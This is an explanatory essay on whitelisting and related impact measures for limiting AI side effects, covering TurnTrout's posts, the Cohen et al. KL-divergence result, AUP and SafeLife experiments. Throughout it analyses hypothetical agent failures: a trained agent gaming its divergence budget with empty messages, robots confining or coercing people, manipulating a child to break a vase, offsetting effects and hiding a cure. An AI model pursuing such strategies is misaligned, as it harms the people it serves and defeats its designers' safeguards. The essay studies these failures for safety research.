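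The floor shows why this is hard. With λ at 5, breaking up a floor of 100 tiles used to have a penalty of 5. If the designer translates the old rule into a ban on fixed tile → loose tile, the penalty becomes 500. Setting the weight at 0.05 per tile brings the total back to 5, but then lifting a single tile has a penalty of 0.05. It may have had none before, since a floor with one tile missing is still a floor. To match the old penalties exactly, the rule would have to depend on the whole arrangement of tiles, but whitelisting was supposed to deal with one object at a time.

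An ordinary software update can cause this problem even in agents that aren't very advanced. If a new version of the classifier merges "weed" with "garden plant", or starts outlining the pieces of a chair instead of the whole chair, the old list no longer means what it did. A designer could preserve the list's meaning by keeping the old classifier just for calculating penalties, but that would also preserve all the old classifier's mistakes.

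### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers can keep the agent's behaviour close to that of people they trust instead of listing allowed effects. They train a model to imitate those people's policy, meaning the probability that they take each action in each situation, and then penalize the agent for departing from the model. This is a common way to train chatbots, starting from a model that predicts human text.

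Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this constraint becomes unreliable when the agent is very capable and the model is honest about what it doesn't know. (The conference version appeared in 2025.)

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ model) = Σ P_agent(a) × ln [P_agent(a) / P_model(a)]

The sum is over the possible actions a, and the divergence is measured in nats. If the model gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agent takes it every time, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the model gives the action a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, so no finite budget allows the action.

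If trusted people would never take a certain action, an agent measured against their actual policy would get an infinite penalty for taking it. But a model that has seen only some of their behaviour can't rule the action out in a new situation. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is only about 6.9 nats, and an agent with a budget of 10 nats can take the action.

The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. According to the theorem, if something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn nearly the greatest possible reward from then on while staying within a limited divergence from the predictor. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the unprecedented event, and doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

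The proof pairs each explanation of the trusted people's behaviour with a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. Since the event has never happened, no data can distinguish them, and the predictor must give both some weight. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer explanation has about a billionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent that behaves as the longer one predicts will therefore use at most about 21 nats (30 × ln 2) over its whole life.

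More training data doesn't help much. It reduces the number of simple events that have never happened, but the researchers prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters for safety only if earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work. The ideal predictor is also impossible to build, so they looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral.

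They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. In each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent was allowed a total divergence from Mixtral of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the scoring model gave each one a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early on to start this pattern. After that, Mixtral assigned a fairly high probability to further empty messages, so continuing used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

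In pairwise comparisons of the conversations, another language model rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 percent. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget didn't restore normal behaviour. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent commit to behaviour to which the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 per conversation. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget as measured against the model but went well beyond it as measured against real people.

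The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour incurs little penalty. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour incurs little penalty because it is easy to describe, since silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which considers every explanation that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those considered, an agent that stays within its budget relative to this imitator also stays within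 it relative to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

### Actions and effects

A policy constraint limits how the agent acts, while a whitelist limits what happens to objects. If a robot cleans plates with a jet of steam, which nobody in the recordings did, the whitelist allows this as long as dirty plates become clean ones. A policy constraint would penalize the unfamiliar method. But trusted people don't burn down forests or hide insulin, so a constraint based on their actual policy would rule out many harms that a whitelist permits.

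The theorem doesn't apply directly to a plain whitelist, because the predictor has to give unseen behaviour some probability, whereas the whitelist gives an unseen transition the full penalty. In this respect a whitelist is closer to the pessimistic imitator.

The lesson about uncertainty applies to any version of whitelisting that reduces the penalty in doubtful cases. The latent-space version reduces it for unseen changes that resemble recorded ones, and the discount for noise reduces it for slow damage. An agent that maximizes reward will look for the cases where harm is penalized least, so a penalty that is about right on average may not protect much.

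A whitelist agent can also gain a great deal by accepting a single penalty, as the silent teacher did. If opening a locked gate isn't on the list, the robot loses 5 points for opening it once. It can then cut down and burn every tree on the other side without further penalty, because tree → log and log → ash are both allowed.

The pessimistic imitator asks for help when it can't tell what a trusted person would do, which could happen at the edge of a forest even if the robot had burned logs many times before. TurnTrout's agent asks only when a missing transition blocks a rewarding plan, so it might ask about the gate but would have no reason to ask about the trees.

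## Whose changes count: the agent's own or everyone's

In most of the examples so far, the robot loses points only for changes it causes. TurnTrout's basic penalty covers everybody's changes, so the robot loses as many points when a child drops a mug as when it drops one itself. This makes the robot clingy, because it gains by stopping other people from breaking things.

Suppose a family ordinarily causes three unlisted changes a day, such as a broken mug, a torn curtain and a burnt pan. With λ at 5, the robot loses 15 points a day. If it can prevent all three by locking the family out of most rooms, and doing so uses only 1 point of effort a day, it is 14 points a day better off.

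A penalty on raw distance would make the robot even clingier, because it would then have a reason to resist every change. Under a whitelist, the family can wash plates and fold laundry all day without adding to the robot's penalty. But families also do many things that nobody recorded, and the robot still has a reason to resist those.

### Keeping everything still

TurnTrout thought the easiest course for the agent might be to put objects into some kind of protected stasis and then do its task around them, depending on how large the penalty was compared with the task reward. For a vase, this could mean a locked glass case. The agent might also do this to people, since they cause most of the unlisted changes in a house. He took some consolation in the fact that a whitelist would penalize taking people apart for raw materials, which researchers often worry a very capable AI would do.

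The robot can gain by confining a person even if the whitelist penalizes confinement. If "free person → confined person" is a change of class and isn't on the list, the robot loses 5 points for confining somebody, but only once. It loses 5 points every day for a free person who causes one unlisted change a day. Confinement therefore leaves the robot better off from the second day, and by more than 18,000 points after ten years. Raising λ doesn't help, because it increases the penalties avoided along with the penalty for confinement. A very low λ would make confinement not worth the effort, but it wouldn't protect the vase either.

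TurnTrout added that stasis might not be a problem if the agent's goals were nearly right and the penalty were sensibly sized. An agent that already cares about people's freedom would lose a lot of ordinary reward by locking them up.

It's hard to penalize an agent only for the changes it causes, because it's hard to say which changes those are. TurnTrout called this problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures" and gave the example of a small forest fire in California. An agent might light the fire in plain view, persuade somebody to light it, incite somebody without meaning to, or do something trivial that leads to a fire through a long chain of accidents. In each case the fire happens if the agent acts and not otherwise. He suspected that people regard some of these fires as beyond their control mainly because they can't foresee them, and an agent that foresaw everything would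 not have that excuse.

### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the post, considered clinginess the most damning of the failures it described. He proposed as a test that adding a safeguard to an agent whose goals are already right should not make those goals wrong.

Suppose a robot wants exactly what its owners want, and it values their children's pottery afternoon at 3 points even though one pot will probably break. It would set out the clay if it had no whitelist, but a whitelist penalty of λ = 5 lowers the afternoon's value to −2 points, so it cancels the pottery. Demski thought a clingy agent might even try to take control of everything it could ever reach, to install impact-reducing measures everywhere.

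The test is probably too hard for any soft penalty to pass if it is applied strictly. Even a whitelist that covered only the robot's own acts would stop a well-meaning robot from doing some useful things that nobody had recorded. But Demski was right to treat clinginess as much worse than this timidity, because a clingy robot interferes with people.

He also described a dilemma about how long a period the penalty should cover. If it covers only the immediate effects of each action, the agent has no reason to prevent damage that happens after it has finished. A robot could balance a vase on the edge of a shelf and leave before the vase fell. If the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent may try to hold everything still. Or it may finish its task and then make the rest of the world look as if the task had never been done, which is another case of offsetting.

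### A quota for what would have happened anyway

The quota in TurnTrout's original post partly fixes this problem. It applies an inaction baseline to counts of transitions, so the agent loses points only for transitions beyond the number that would have happened if it had done nothing.

If a family would have broken two mugs a week without the robot, the robot receives no penalty for the first two mugs broken in any week, so it no longer gains by guarding them. TurnTrout said this implies that the agent will do no worse than if it took no action, though he added that the result might still be undesirable.

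One weakness is that a count doesn't record who broke what. If the robot carries the mugs so that the family breaks none, it can smash two itself without penalty.

The more serious problem is that people react to the agent. Suppose the family starts cooking more because the robot does the washing-up, and now breaks four mugs a week. That is two over the quota, so the robot loses 10 points. It can avoid this penalty by discouraging the family from cooking. TurnTrout thought that people want to be free to respond to what the agent does, but the inaction baseline protects only what they would have done without it. He thought whitelisting came close to what we want when the agent is alone in its environment.

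The same fault could be more serious outside the kitchen. One commenter imagined an agent that discovers a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because telling people would lead them to do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. TurnTrout agreed that this could happen, but thought less benign failures were more likely. The commenter also pointed out that people who disliked the agent's plans might take drastic action to stop it. This is a reaction too, so the agent would have a reason to manipulate those people into leaving it alone.

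It is also unclear what would happen if the agent did nothing. TurnTrout thought it far more likely that the builders would conclude the design had failed and try another than that everyone else would carry on as before, which is what people tend to picture. The quota would then include whatever the replacement did. If the replacement also calculated what would happen if it did nothing, each calculation would require another.

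### Giving people the right to change their minds

In a follow-up published on 30 June 2018, two weeks after the original post, TurnTrout tried to isolate the effects an agent is responsible for. Its two characters are Ma Sheen, the AI, and Hugh Mann, who can stand for one person or for everybody else.

Formally, they play a stochastic game, which consists of a set of players, the possible states of the world, the legal actions in each state, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the payoffs. Doing nothing is always legal. The notation is:

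- π_H and π_M are Hugh's and Ma's policies, meaning what each does in every state.
- π_M:t is Ma's policy for the first t steps, followed by inaction, so π_M:0 means that she never acts.
- effects(π_H, π_M) is the set of all side effects, immediate and delayed, that occur if they follow those policies.

In the simplest case, each of them acts once. Ma has two buttons in front of her, one that razes a city for 0.001 points of reward and one that doesn't. Her penalty should cover whatever happens if she acts and wouldn't happen if she did nothing:

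effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, π_M:0)

The minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. With only one move each, Hugh has no chance to respond to Ma, so this formula gives the right answer.

In the next case, which TurnTrout calls stationary, Hugh and Ma act repeatedly, but nothing either of them does changes which actions are available later or how those actions work. The buttons are still there, and some take effect on the next turn while others take longer. Hugh can now watch Ma and change his mind.

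Suppose Ma presses a button that cracks a window, and Hugh sees this and presses a button that floods a cellar. Hugh would not have pressed his button if Ma had done nothing, so the simple formula penalizes her for the flooded cellar as well as the cracked window.

TurnTrout's repair is to imagine that Ma does nothing but Hugh behaves as if he had seen her carry out her plan. If π_H | π_M stands for what Hugh does after seeing that plan, the penalized effects are:

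effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, π_M:0)

| Effect | Happens in reality | Ma idle, Hugh sees her idle | Ma idle, Hugh acts as if she had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window cracks | Yes | No | No |
| Cellar floods | Yes | No | Yes |

The flood now appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out, so Ma loses points only for the window. Imagining Hugh pressing his button without her makes sense here because the button works the same way whatever she has done.

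### One step at a time

One person's actions change what others can do. Suppose Ma pushes a vase within Hugh's reach, and Hugh decides to break it. In the imagined version, Ma never pushed the vase, so Hugh's swing misses and the vase survives. Because the vase breaks only in reality, the formula penalizes Ma for Hugh's decision.

TurnTrout's answer, which he calls the iterative case, is to examine Ma's plan one action at a time. For each step t, she simulates two futures. In one she follows her plan up to and including step t and then stops. In the other she stops one step earlier. Any effect found only in the first future depends on her action at step t. A formula that fits this description is:

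effects(π_H, π_M:t) − effects(π_H | π_M:t, π_M:t−1)

The candidates for a penalty are all the effects that any of these comparisons turns up.

This can penalize Ma for things that never happen. Suppose she pushes a vase off a table at step 1, knowing she can catch it at step 2, and then catches it. The comparison for step 1 assumes she stops acting after the push, so it predicts a broken vase that would have stayed on the table if she hadn't pushed it, and adds the break to the list of effects. TurnTrout therefore keeps only the effects that also occur at the same time step when Ma carries out her whole plan.

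Scoring a plan of T steps takes T comparisons, each with two simulations, plus one simulation of the whole plan. The number of simulations grows with T but not with the number of people, because Hugh stands for all of them at once. Each simulation does get harder as more people take part. The robot that works for 200 steps needs 401 simulations. If each covers all 200 steps, the robot has to simulate about 80,000 steps to score a single plan.

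Matching each effect exactly also closes a loophole in the quota. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth if Ma does nothing. She can't escape the penalty for destruction she causes just by arguing that it would have happened anyway. She escapes it only if the asteroid would have destroyed the same objects in the same way at the same moment.

However, exact matching can also bring clinginess back. Suppose Ma stands in Hugh's way for one step, so he drops a glass at step 58 instead of step 57. The later break counts as a different effect, which occurs only because Ma delayed him, so she incurs a penalty for a glass he would have broken anyway.

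To use the method with a whitelist, the agent can count the objects that make each unlisted transition at each time step and compare the counts between simulations. TurnTrout was fairly confident that this needed only simple arithmetic on the counts. He thought the method would also work in a latent space, by penalizing only the movements that the comparisons attribute to the agent.

### The vase on the belt

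A commenter objected that comparing one step at a time would miss delayed damage, such as a vase crashing several steps after the agent put it on a conveyor belt. By then the vase is on the belt in both futures being compared, so the agent incurs no penalty.

The agent could still lose points when the vase went from near the belt to on it, but only if that change was missing from the whitelist. Whoever made the list would have to know that this belt breaks vases. In a vase factory, the same change may just take the vase to the next stage of production. Making the list would therefore require accurate causal knowledge about each task, which the commenter thought was a lot to ask. An agent could also exploit chains of events too complicated to model by starting each one with a permitted change.

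TurnTrout conceded that the objection was correct for the post as written, and clarified what he meant. Both simulations for step t continue into the future. An effect at any later moment counts if it appears only in the simulation that includes the agent's latest action and also happens under the full plan. The comparison for the step in which the agent loads the belt now includes the crash, and the agent is penalized for it exactly once.

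This solves the belt problem, but it seems to undo the solution for the vase that Hugh breaks. In the comparison for the step where Ma pushes the vase, Hugh breaks it in one future and can't reach it in the other. Hugh also breaks it in reality, so the break counts against Ma.

| What Ma does | Comparing effects only at the current step | Letting both simulations run on |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a vase on a belt, which later breaks it | No penalty | Penalty |
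| Pushes a vase toward Hugh, who later breaks it | No penalty | Penalty |

TurnTrout wanted a penalty for the belt but none for Hugh, which neither column gives. The formula needs another rule that ignores an effect if Hugh's choice comes between Ma's action and that effect. To apply it, the agent must know which parts of the world make choices and which are only machinery.

It is not obvious where to draw the line. The same commenter suggested replacing Hugh with the whole environment, because things other than people can react to an agent. For example, a cat might bolt from the robot and knock over a lamp. But if the agent isn't penalized for anything its surroundings do in response, it may again escape the penalty for the belt.

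### What the method assumes

TurnTrout assumed that the agent is omniscient, so it perfectly predicts other agents' behavior and the consequences of every action. If its counterfactuals are inexact, some clinginess returns. Suppose each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly showing that a child's accident depended on the robot's latest action, and that the errors are independent. Over 200 comparisons, the chance of at least one error is about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With λ at 5, each accident then lowers the robot's score by about 0.9 points on average, enough to make some interference worthwhile.

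He suggested that a powerful but imperfect model might work instead, though he left the details for later. The agent could compare how likely an effect is if it acts and if it doesn't. If a vase has a 90 percent chance of breaking when the robot acts, but only a 3 percent chance otherwise, the breakage would count mostly against the robot.

The method also assumes that the agent can identify every other agent that matters. TurnTrout thought this would be difficult to do reliably but saw no way around it. And the agent must reason sensibly about an imagined world in which Hugh responds to something that never happened there. If Hugh's behaviour follows from his circumstances, such a world is impossible, and philosophers and computer scientists have yet to agree on how to reason about impossible cases.

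When the commenter said that predicting long chains of events was a lot to ask, TurnTrout agreed. He had wanted to find out what a solution would look like with unlimited knowledge and computing power. That is a reasonable way to explore a problem, but the follow-up therefore doesn't offer a method for the household robots he hoped whitelisting would help.

### Letting somebody else break the vase

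Even if the method works as he intended, it creates an incentive for scapegoating. Once Hugh's choices no longer count against Ma, she can avoid a penalty by getting him to make the changes for her.

Suppose a vase stands in the robot's way, and breaking it would save 2 points. With λ at 5, the robot won't break it. But if it can persuade a child to smash the vase by saying there is a coin inside, and this takes half a point of effort, it gains 1.5 points and incurs no penalty.

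More capable agents could do worse things. If Ma can affect Hugh only from outside, she can threaten him with something terrible unless he carries out her plan. If she can also interfere with his body or brain, she can coerce him more directly. Threats wouldn't work on somebody known to be indifferent to every outcome, but few people are like that.

TurnTrout didn't think this problem was specific to his formula. He thought impact measures lie along a continuum. At one end, the agent is penalized for every difference from the world in which it did nothing, including other people's reactions, so it benefits from restricting their freedom. This problem is worse without an inaction baseline. At the other end, the agent isn't penalized for what people do, which is safe only if nobody can corrupt those people.

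He thought the version that exempts people's choices would probably pass Demski's test. An agent with good goals would have no reason to manipulate anyone, and it would protect objects from other people only as far as its plans required. But an agent with bad goals would remain about as dangerous as before, which is a poor result for a safeguard meant to limit the damage from mistaken goals.

A rule against manipulating people would help, but it would be hard to write. A commenter proposed learning an impact measure that rates manipulation as a very large impact. TurnTrout replied that manipulation is hard to define because the idea depends on value judgments about free will. Ma may force Hugh at gunpoint to break a vase, or she may do something ordinary after which he decides to break it. TurnTrout knew of no way to separate these cases without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.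 Penalizing Ma for eliminating Hugh would be hard to do reliably, and it would still allow other forms of coercion.

He guessed that a better solution, if there was one, might use something like the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory that divides a result among the players according to how much difference each one makes, averaged over every order in which they could join. If the vase breaks only when Ma pushes it and Hugh also hits it, each is responsible for half, so with λ at 5, Ma loses 2.5 points.

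But the Shapley value gives the same answer in the gunpoint case. If Hugh would never have broken the vase without the threat, and Ma would never have broken it herself, each is again responsible for half. So the rule would not distinguish a threat from an ordinary push.

In the discussion of the first post, TurnTrout had thought it unlikely that responsibility was too closely tied to ethics to have a compact solution. After working through these cases, he was slightly more pessimistic, though he thought he could easily have missed something in so short a time.

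### Is the whitelist to blame?

The derivation doesn't depend on a whitelist. The function effects() can use any measure that turns a pair of world states into a set of side effects, and the choice between restricting people and manipulating them arises with every such measure. In the experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent that took the sushi off the belt was clingy even though it had no whitelist.

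The trade-off may not be so general. The commenter who brought up the belt example questioned whether penalizing an agent for people's reactions must lead to stasis, since putting people in stasis is a very large effect. The agent might instead learn to avoid undue influence over people. TurnTrout didn't see how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

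The commenter's point is a good one for measures that penalize large effects more heavily. It helps a basic whitelist much less, because with a single λ the robot gets the same penalty for a broken mug as for a confined person. In this respect whitelisting is more vulnerable than some of its rivals, although it is less clingy than raw distance about the changes on its list.

The commenter also suspected that the real choice was between the inaction baseline and the step-by-step comparison. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to offset, but the agent can't escape the penalty by working through other people. The step-by-step comparison gives it less reason to offset but lets it manipulate people freely. A combination might avoid both faults, but the commenter didn't say how to build one.

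TurnTrout proposed a solution without a whitelist. The agent would know every change that would have happened to every object without it, and at each step it would lose points according to how far the actual changes differed from those. He thought this might prevent both manipulation and stasis, but it would tie the world to a single course of history. The commenter replied that it would still lead to offsetting. If the agent deflected an asteroid, people would go on living and acting, so every later year would differ from the history in which the asteroid hit. The agent would then have a reason to bring the world closer to that history.

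TurnTrout later argued that scapegoating is possible only when a method explicitly assigns responsibility and gives some parts of the world special status as agents. On that view, any penalty on changes in the world that exempts other people's choices has this problem, whether or not it uses a whitelist. A penalty without that exemption avoids scapegoating but has to deal with clinginess another way, as his later impact measure, AUP, tries to do.

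## Why the idea was hardly developed further

Nearly everything published about whitelisting appeared in June 2018: TurnTrout's post, the accompanying paper and code, and the follow-up on clinginess two weeks later. He had worked on the idea in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules by computer. The only published test used 100 small gridworlds, and nobody seems to have tried the method in a richer environment since.

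In July 2018, TurnTrout, whose real name is Alexander Turner, won the second prize of $2,500 for his posts on whitelisting and clinginess in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). Twelve people had entered, and the first prize of $7,500 went to Vanessa Kosoy for a research agenda based on learning theory. The organizers were especially happy with how much good discussion Turner's two posts had produced.

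TurnTrout won again in the next round, which covered the rest of 2018, but for a different idea, AUP. According to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*, he received one of two first prizes of $7,500. Fourteen later posts on the forum link to his post on whitelisting, the last from November 2019. Most are newsletters or general discussions of impact measures.

TurnTrout publicly explained why he changed course, and other researchers explained why they doubted the whole aim. The reasons nobody else took up the method can only be inferred.

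### Sixteen requirements

The follow-up on clinginess had left TurnTrout with an unpleasant choice between agents that restrict people and agents that use them. He took this as strong evidence that impact had no simple definition. On 2 September 2018 he published a list of 16 requirements for an impact measure that would be safe even in an arbitrarily powerful agent, and wrote that no existing approach met them.

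| Requirement | How a learned whitelist does |
|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on human values | Fails: the list comes from changes that people find acceptable |
| Gives the same score however the agent represents the world | Fails: the penalty can change when a floor becomes tiles |
| Works in any environment | Fails: a list made in a kitchen is no use in an arcade game |
| Penalizes a change more if it is harder to reverse | Fails: if neither change is listed, folding a letter and burning it both incur λ |
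| Penalizes plans that would be dangerous if somebody switched the agent off halfway | Mostly fails: a robot juggling glasses changes no object's class until it drops one |
| Avoids both clinginess and scapegoating | Fails |
| Works with any goal and trades impact against reward | Passes |
| Needs only a reasonable amount of computing | Probably passes |

TurnTrout himself reached the verdicts on representation and clinginess. He used "change in object identities" as his example of a measure that depends on how the agent represents the world. The other verdicts follow from applying his definitions.

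He included the first requirement because people want an impact measure in case they fail to teach an AI what they value, and a measure that relies on the same kind of teaching might fail at the same time. This is a fair objection to a penalty that requires a full account of human preferences. It is a weaker objection to a whitelist, which requires only a list of the changes people accept, and one mistake in the recordings usually adds one bad entry to that list.

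The second requirement is harder to meet because a whitelist has to name the changes it allows. An agent that categorizes the world differently from its designers will interpret those names differently.

TurnTrout later added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures. So the list helps explain why he left whitelisting in 2018, but he might not use it against the method now.

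### Objects or abilities

In October 2019 TurnTrout gave a different argument, which applies to every measure based on the state of the world. In 2018 he had assumed that impact consists of changes to things, such as particles moving or objects changing class. He now thought that an event has an impact on somebody when it changes their ability to get what they want.

He asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. The bonus would presumably feel just as important, so the feeling doesn't seem to depend on a particular way of dividing the world into objects. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone.

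He also wrote that people who learn that everything is made of particles and conclude that love can't exist may not know for a while what is worth wanting. They then can't tell which events are a big deal either. He had gone through this himself two years earlier. He argued that if impact meant changes to a fixed set of objects, his doubts about what is worth wanting should not have affected his sense of impact.

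TurnTrout's rule about object classes is a poor definition of impact. Losing your keys, failing an important exam or being locked in a room can be serious without any object changing class. Painting a vase red may change its class but hardly matter. TurnTrout came to see the field's many vase examples as a symptom of the wrong approach, and he admitted that he had contributed some himself.

The argument is persuasive about how people judge events, but less so as a reason to drop object classes from a safeguard. A safeguard can work by detecting something that usually accompanies the harm, as a smoke alarm detects smoke to warn of fire. TurnTrout accepted that something physical has to change before an event can matter to anyone, and that researchers can communicate more easily in terms of effects.

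Objects are also easier to think about. In 2018, TurnTrout found it much easier to imagine how a whitelist could go wrong than how a rule about particles could, even after allowing for his familiarity with his own idea. A homeowner can read the entry "whole glass → broken glass" and delete it, but nobody can inspect a number that measures the agent's general abilities in the same way.

### AUP and the SafeLife tests

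TurnTrout had proposed AUP on 18 September 2018, sixteen days after his list of requirements. The formula in its later, simpler version is:

reward = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The designer gives the agent n auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal. The penalty is λ times the average amount by which the action changes what the agent could achieve on these goals.

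Suppose λ is 1 and there are two auxiliary goals. One gives 6 points for putting the vase on the windowsill, and the other gives 4 for reaching the far wall. If the robot breaks the vase, the first value falls from 6 to 0 and the second stays at 4. The average change is 3, so the robot loses 3 points. Walking around the vase changes neither value by much.

AUP needs no recordings, object classes or list. Its auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want, and can even be random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will also stay able to do what its designers really wanted, once they have corrected their mistakes.

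Unlike whitelisting, AUP ignores the direction of a change, so it also penalizes actions that increase the agent's abilities. TurnTrout intended this, because he wanted to discourage agents from gathering power. But in the example, catching a falling vase raises the first value from 0 to 6 and is penalized as much as breaking one, while a whitelist agent could catch it without penalty.

AUP also measures the agent's abilities, which TurnTrout used as a stand-in for people's abilities. A tall robot that puts the insulin out of its owner's reach can still get it down, so AUP might penalize the move no more than a whitelist would.

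Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. The agent earns reward for tasks such as making grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

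They used a single auxiliary goal, which was generated automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it saw. A neural network learned to compress each view into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

The table compares AUP with an agent that learned by the same algorithm (PPO) without a penalty.

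| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make grey cells, with more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

In a second set of runs on the first task, the AUP agent caused just over half the side effects of the ordinary agent and earned 98 percent of its reward. The advantage is clear, but its size varies. The AUP agent was also sensitive to λ, and it stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough.

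Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, this penalty prevented more damage than AUP, although the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The penalty therefore protected the green cells when little else was changing, which is some evidence against abandoning penalties on the state of the world entirely.

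Nobody seems to have run a whitelist agent in SafeLife. It might have done well at the three quieter tasks, since the cells already come in distinct kinds and the list could have allowed changes to grey and red cells but not green ones. The random yellow cells would have been harder, because the basic whitelist penalty also applies to changes the agent didn't cause.

Researchers were still building on AUP in 2026, when the method for adjusting λ during operation came out. However, TurnTrout has added a note to both his whitelisting and AUP posts saying that he was wrong to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He now thinks reward strengthens whatever inside the agent led to the rewarded behaviour. If so, a penalty may teach a robot to go around vases without giving it the goal of avoiding penalties.

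If he is right, designers can be less sure that either penalty will work outside training. But some of the worst predictions about whitelisting also become less certain. The robot that locks up a family to save 14 points a day does so because its goal is a high score, and a trained robot might not have that goal.

### Was the aim worth pursuing?

Other researchers, including Abram Demski, doubted that penalties of this kind were worth working on. In the discussion of the first post, Demski interpreted TurnTrout as claiming that whitelisting would help with housecleaning robots but stop helping somewhere short of superintelligence. He thought researchers should resist counting such work as AI safety at all.

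He worried about the field as a whole. People might come to believe that having many methods for protecting vases was enough precaution for very intelligent systems. Money meant for reducing threats to humanity's survival might go to research on household robots, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart.

One commenter replied that companies would pay for near-term safety work whatever anyone thought of it, and that excluding the researchers who do it could turn them into opponents and tempt them to exaggerate how well their methods scale. Another said that engineers solve hard problems through many smaller solutions. Demski agreed with this second point but was more afraid that researchers would chase high scores on standard tests and neglect theory.

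TurnTrout defended publishing partial results, arguing that otherwise other people can't see what has been tried or where it failed. He added that a reader who cares only about present-day robots might accept whitelisting at first, then read where it breaks down and realize how deep the problem goes. He didn't expect any laboratory to add a whitelist to a powerful AI and consider the problem solved. He also pointed out that Demski's standard would exclude nearly all safety research, since little of it solves a major problem in one step.

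The disagreement was narrower than it first looked. Demski said he wouldn't have objected if the post had offered whitelisting as an interesting idea that doesn't work, and he later apologized for being hard on a newcomer. The post describes whitelisting's failures at length, so it was unlikely to give readers a false sense of security. Demski's concern would make more sense if whitelisting had grown into a whole literature.

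The commenter who asked about orders such as "make money" also doubted whether impact measures would have any lasting use, and TurnTrout defended them as a backup. To illustrate when a backup is worth having, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the goals are badly wrong, and the penalty would prevent half of the resulting disasters, giving it a 5 percent chance of averting one. If it also reduces the agent's useful work by 5 percent, the designer should include it whenever a disaster would be worse than losing all of that work. A disaster caused by a powerful agent would easily be that bad. This calculation leaves out any disasters that a clingy penalty might itself cause.

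One commenter also suggested that a cautious agent given an order with large effects could list the effects of its plan, score them and check that the list left out nothing important. The commenter who had raised the doubt replied that the score would have to distinguish selling useful gadgets from selling ones that catch fire or running a Ponzi scheme. That seems to require most of the knowledge of human values that the agent was supposed to do without. The commenter who suggested the score thought it could be deliberately conservative, and would give an army's AI specific military objectives rather than tell it to win a war. This is a sensible way to use a limited agent, but people would still have to decide which objectives to set in order to win.

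Doubts continued after TurnTrout moved to AUP. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for his research to support TurnTrout's way of working, but wrote that he expected impact measures to make little progress on the main problems of alignment. TurnTrout then listed reasons someone might be pessimistic. For example, competitors have an incentive to drop a safeguard that slows them down, and if many groups can build powerful AI, it takes only one of them to set the penalty too low.

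Christiano raised another problem. He thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one, in which AI makes the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand or control what is happening. No single system would need to have a larger effect than its users intended, so it isn't clear what an impact penalty would prevent.

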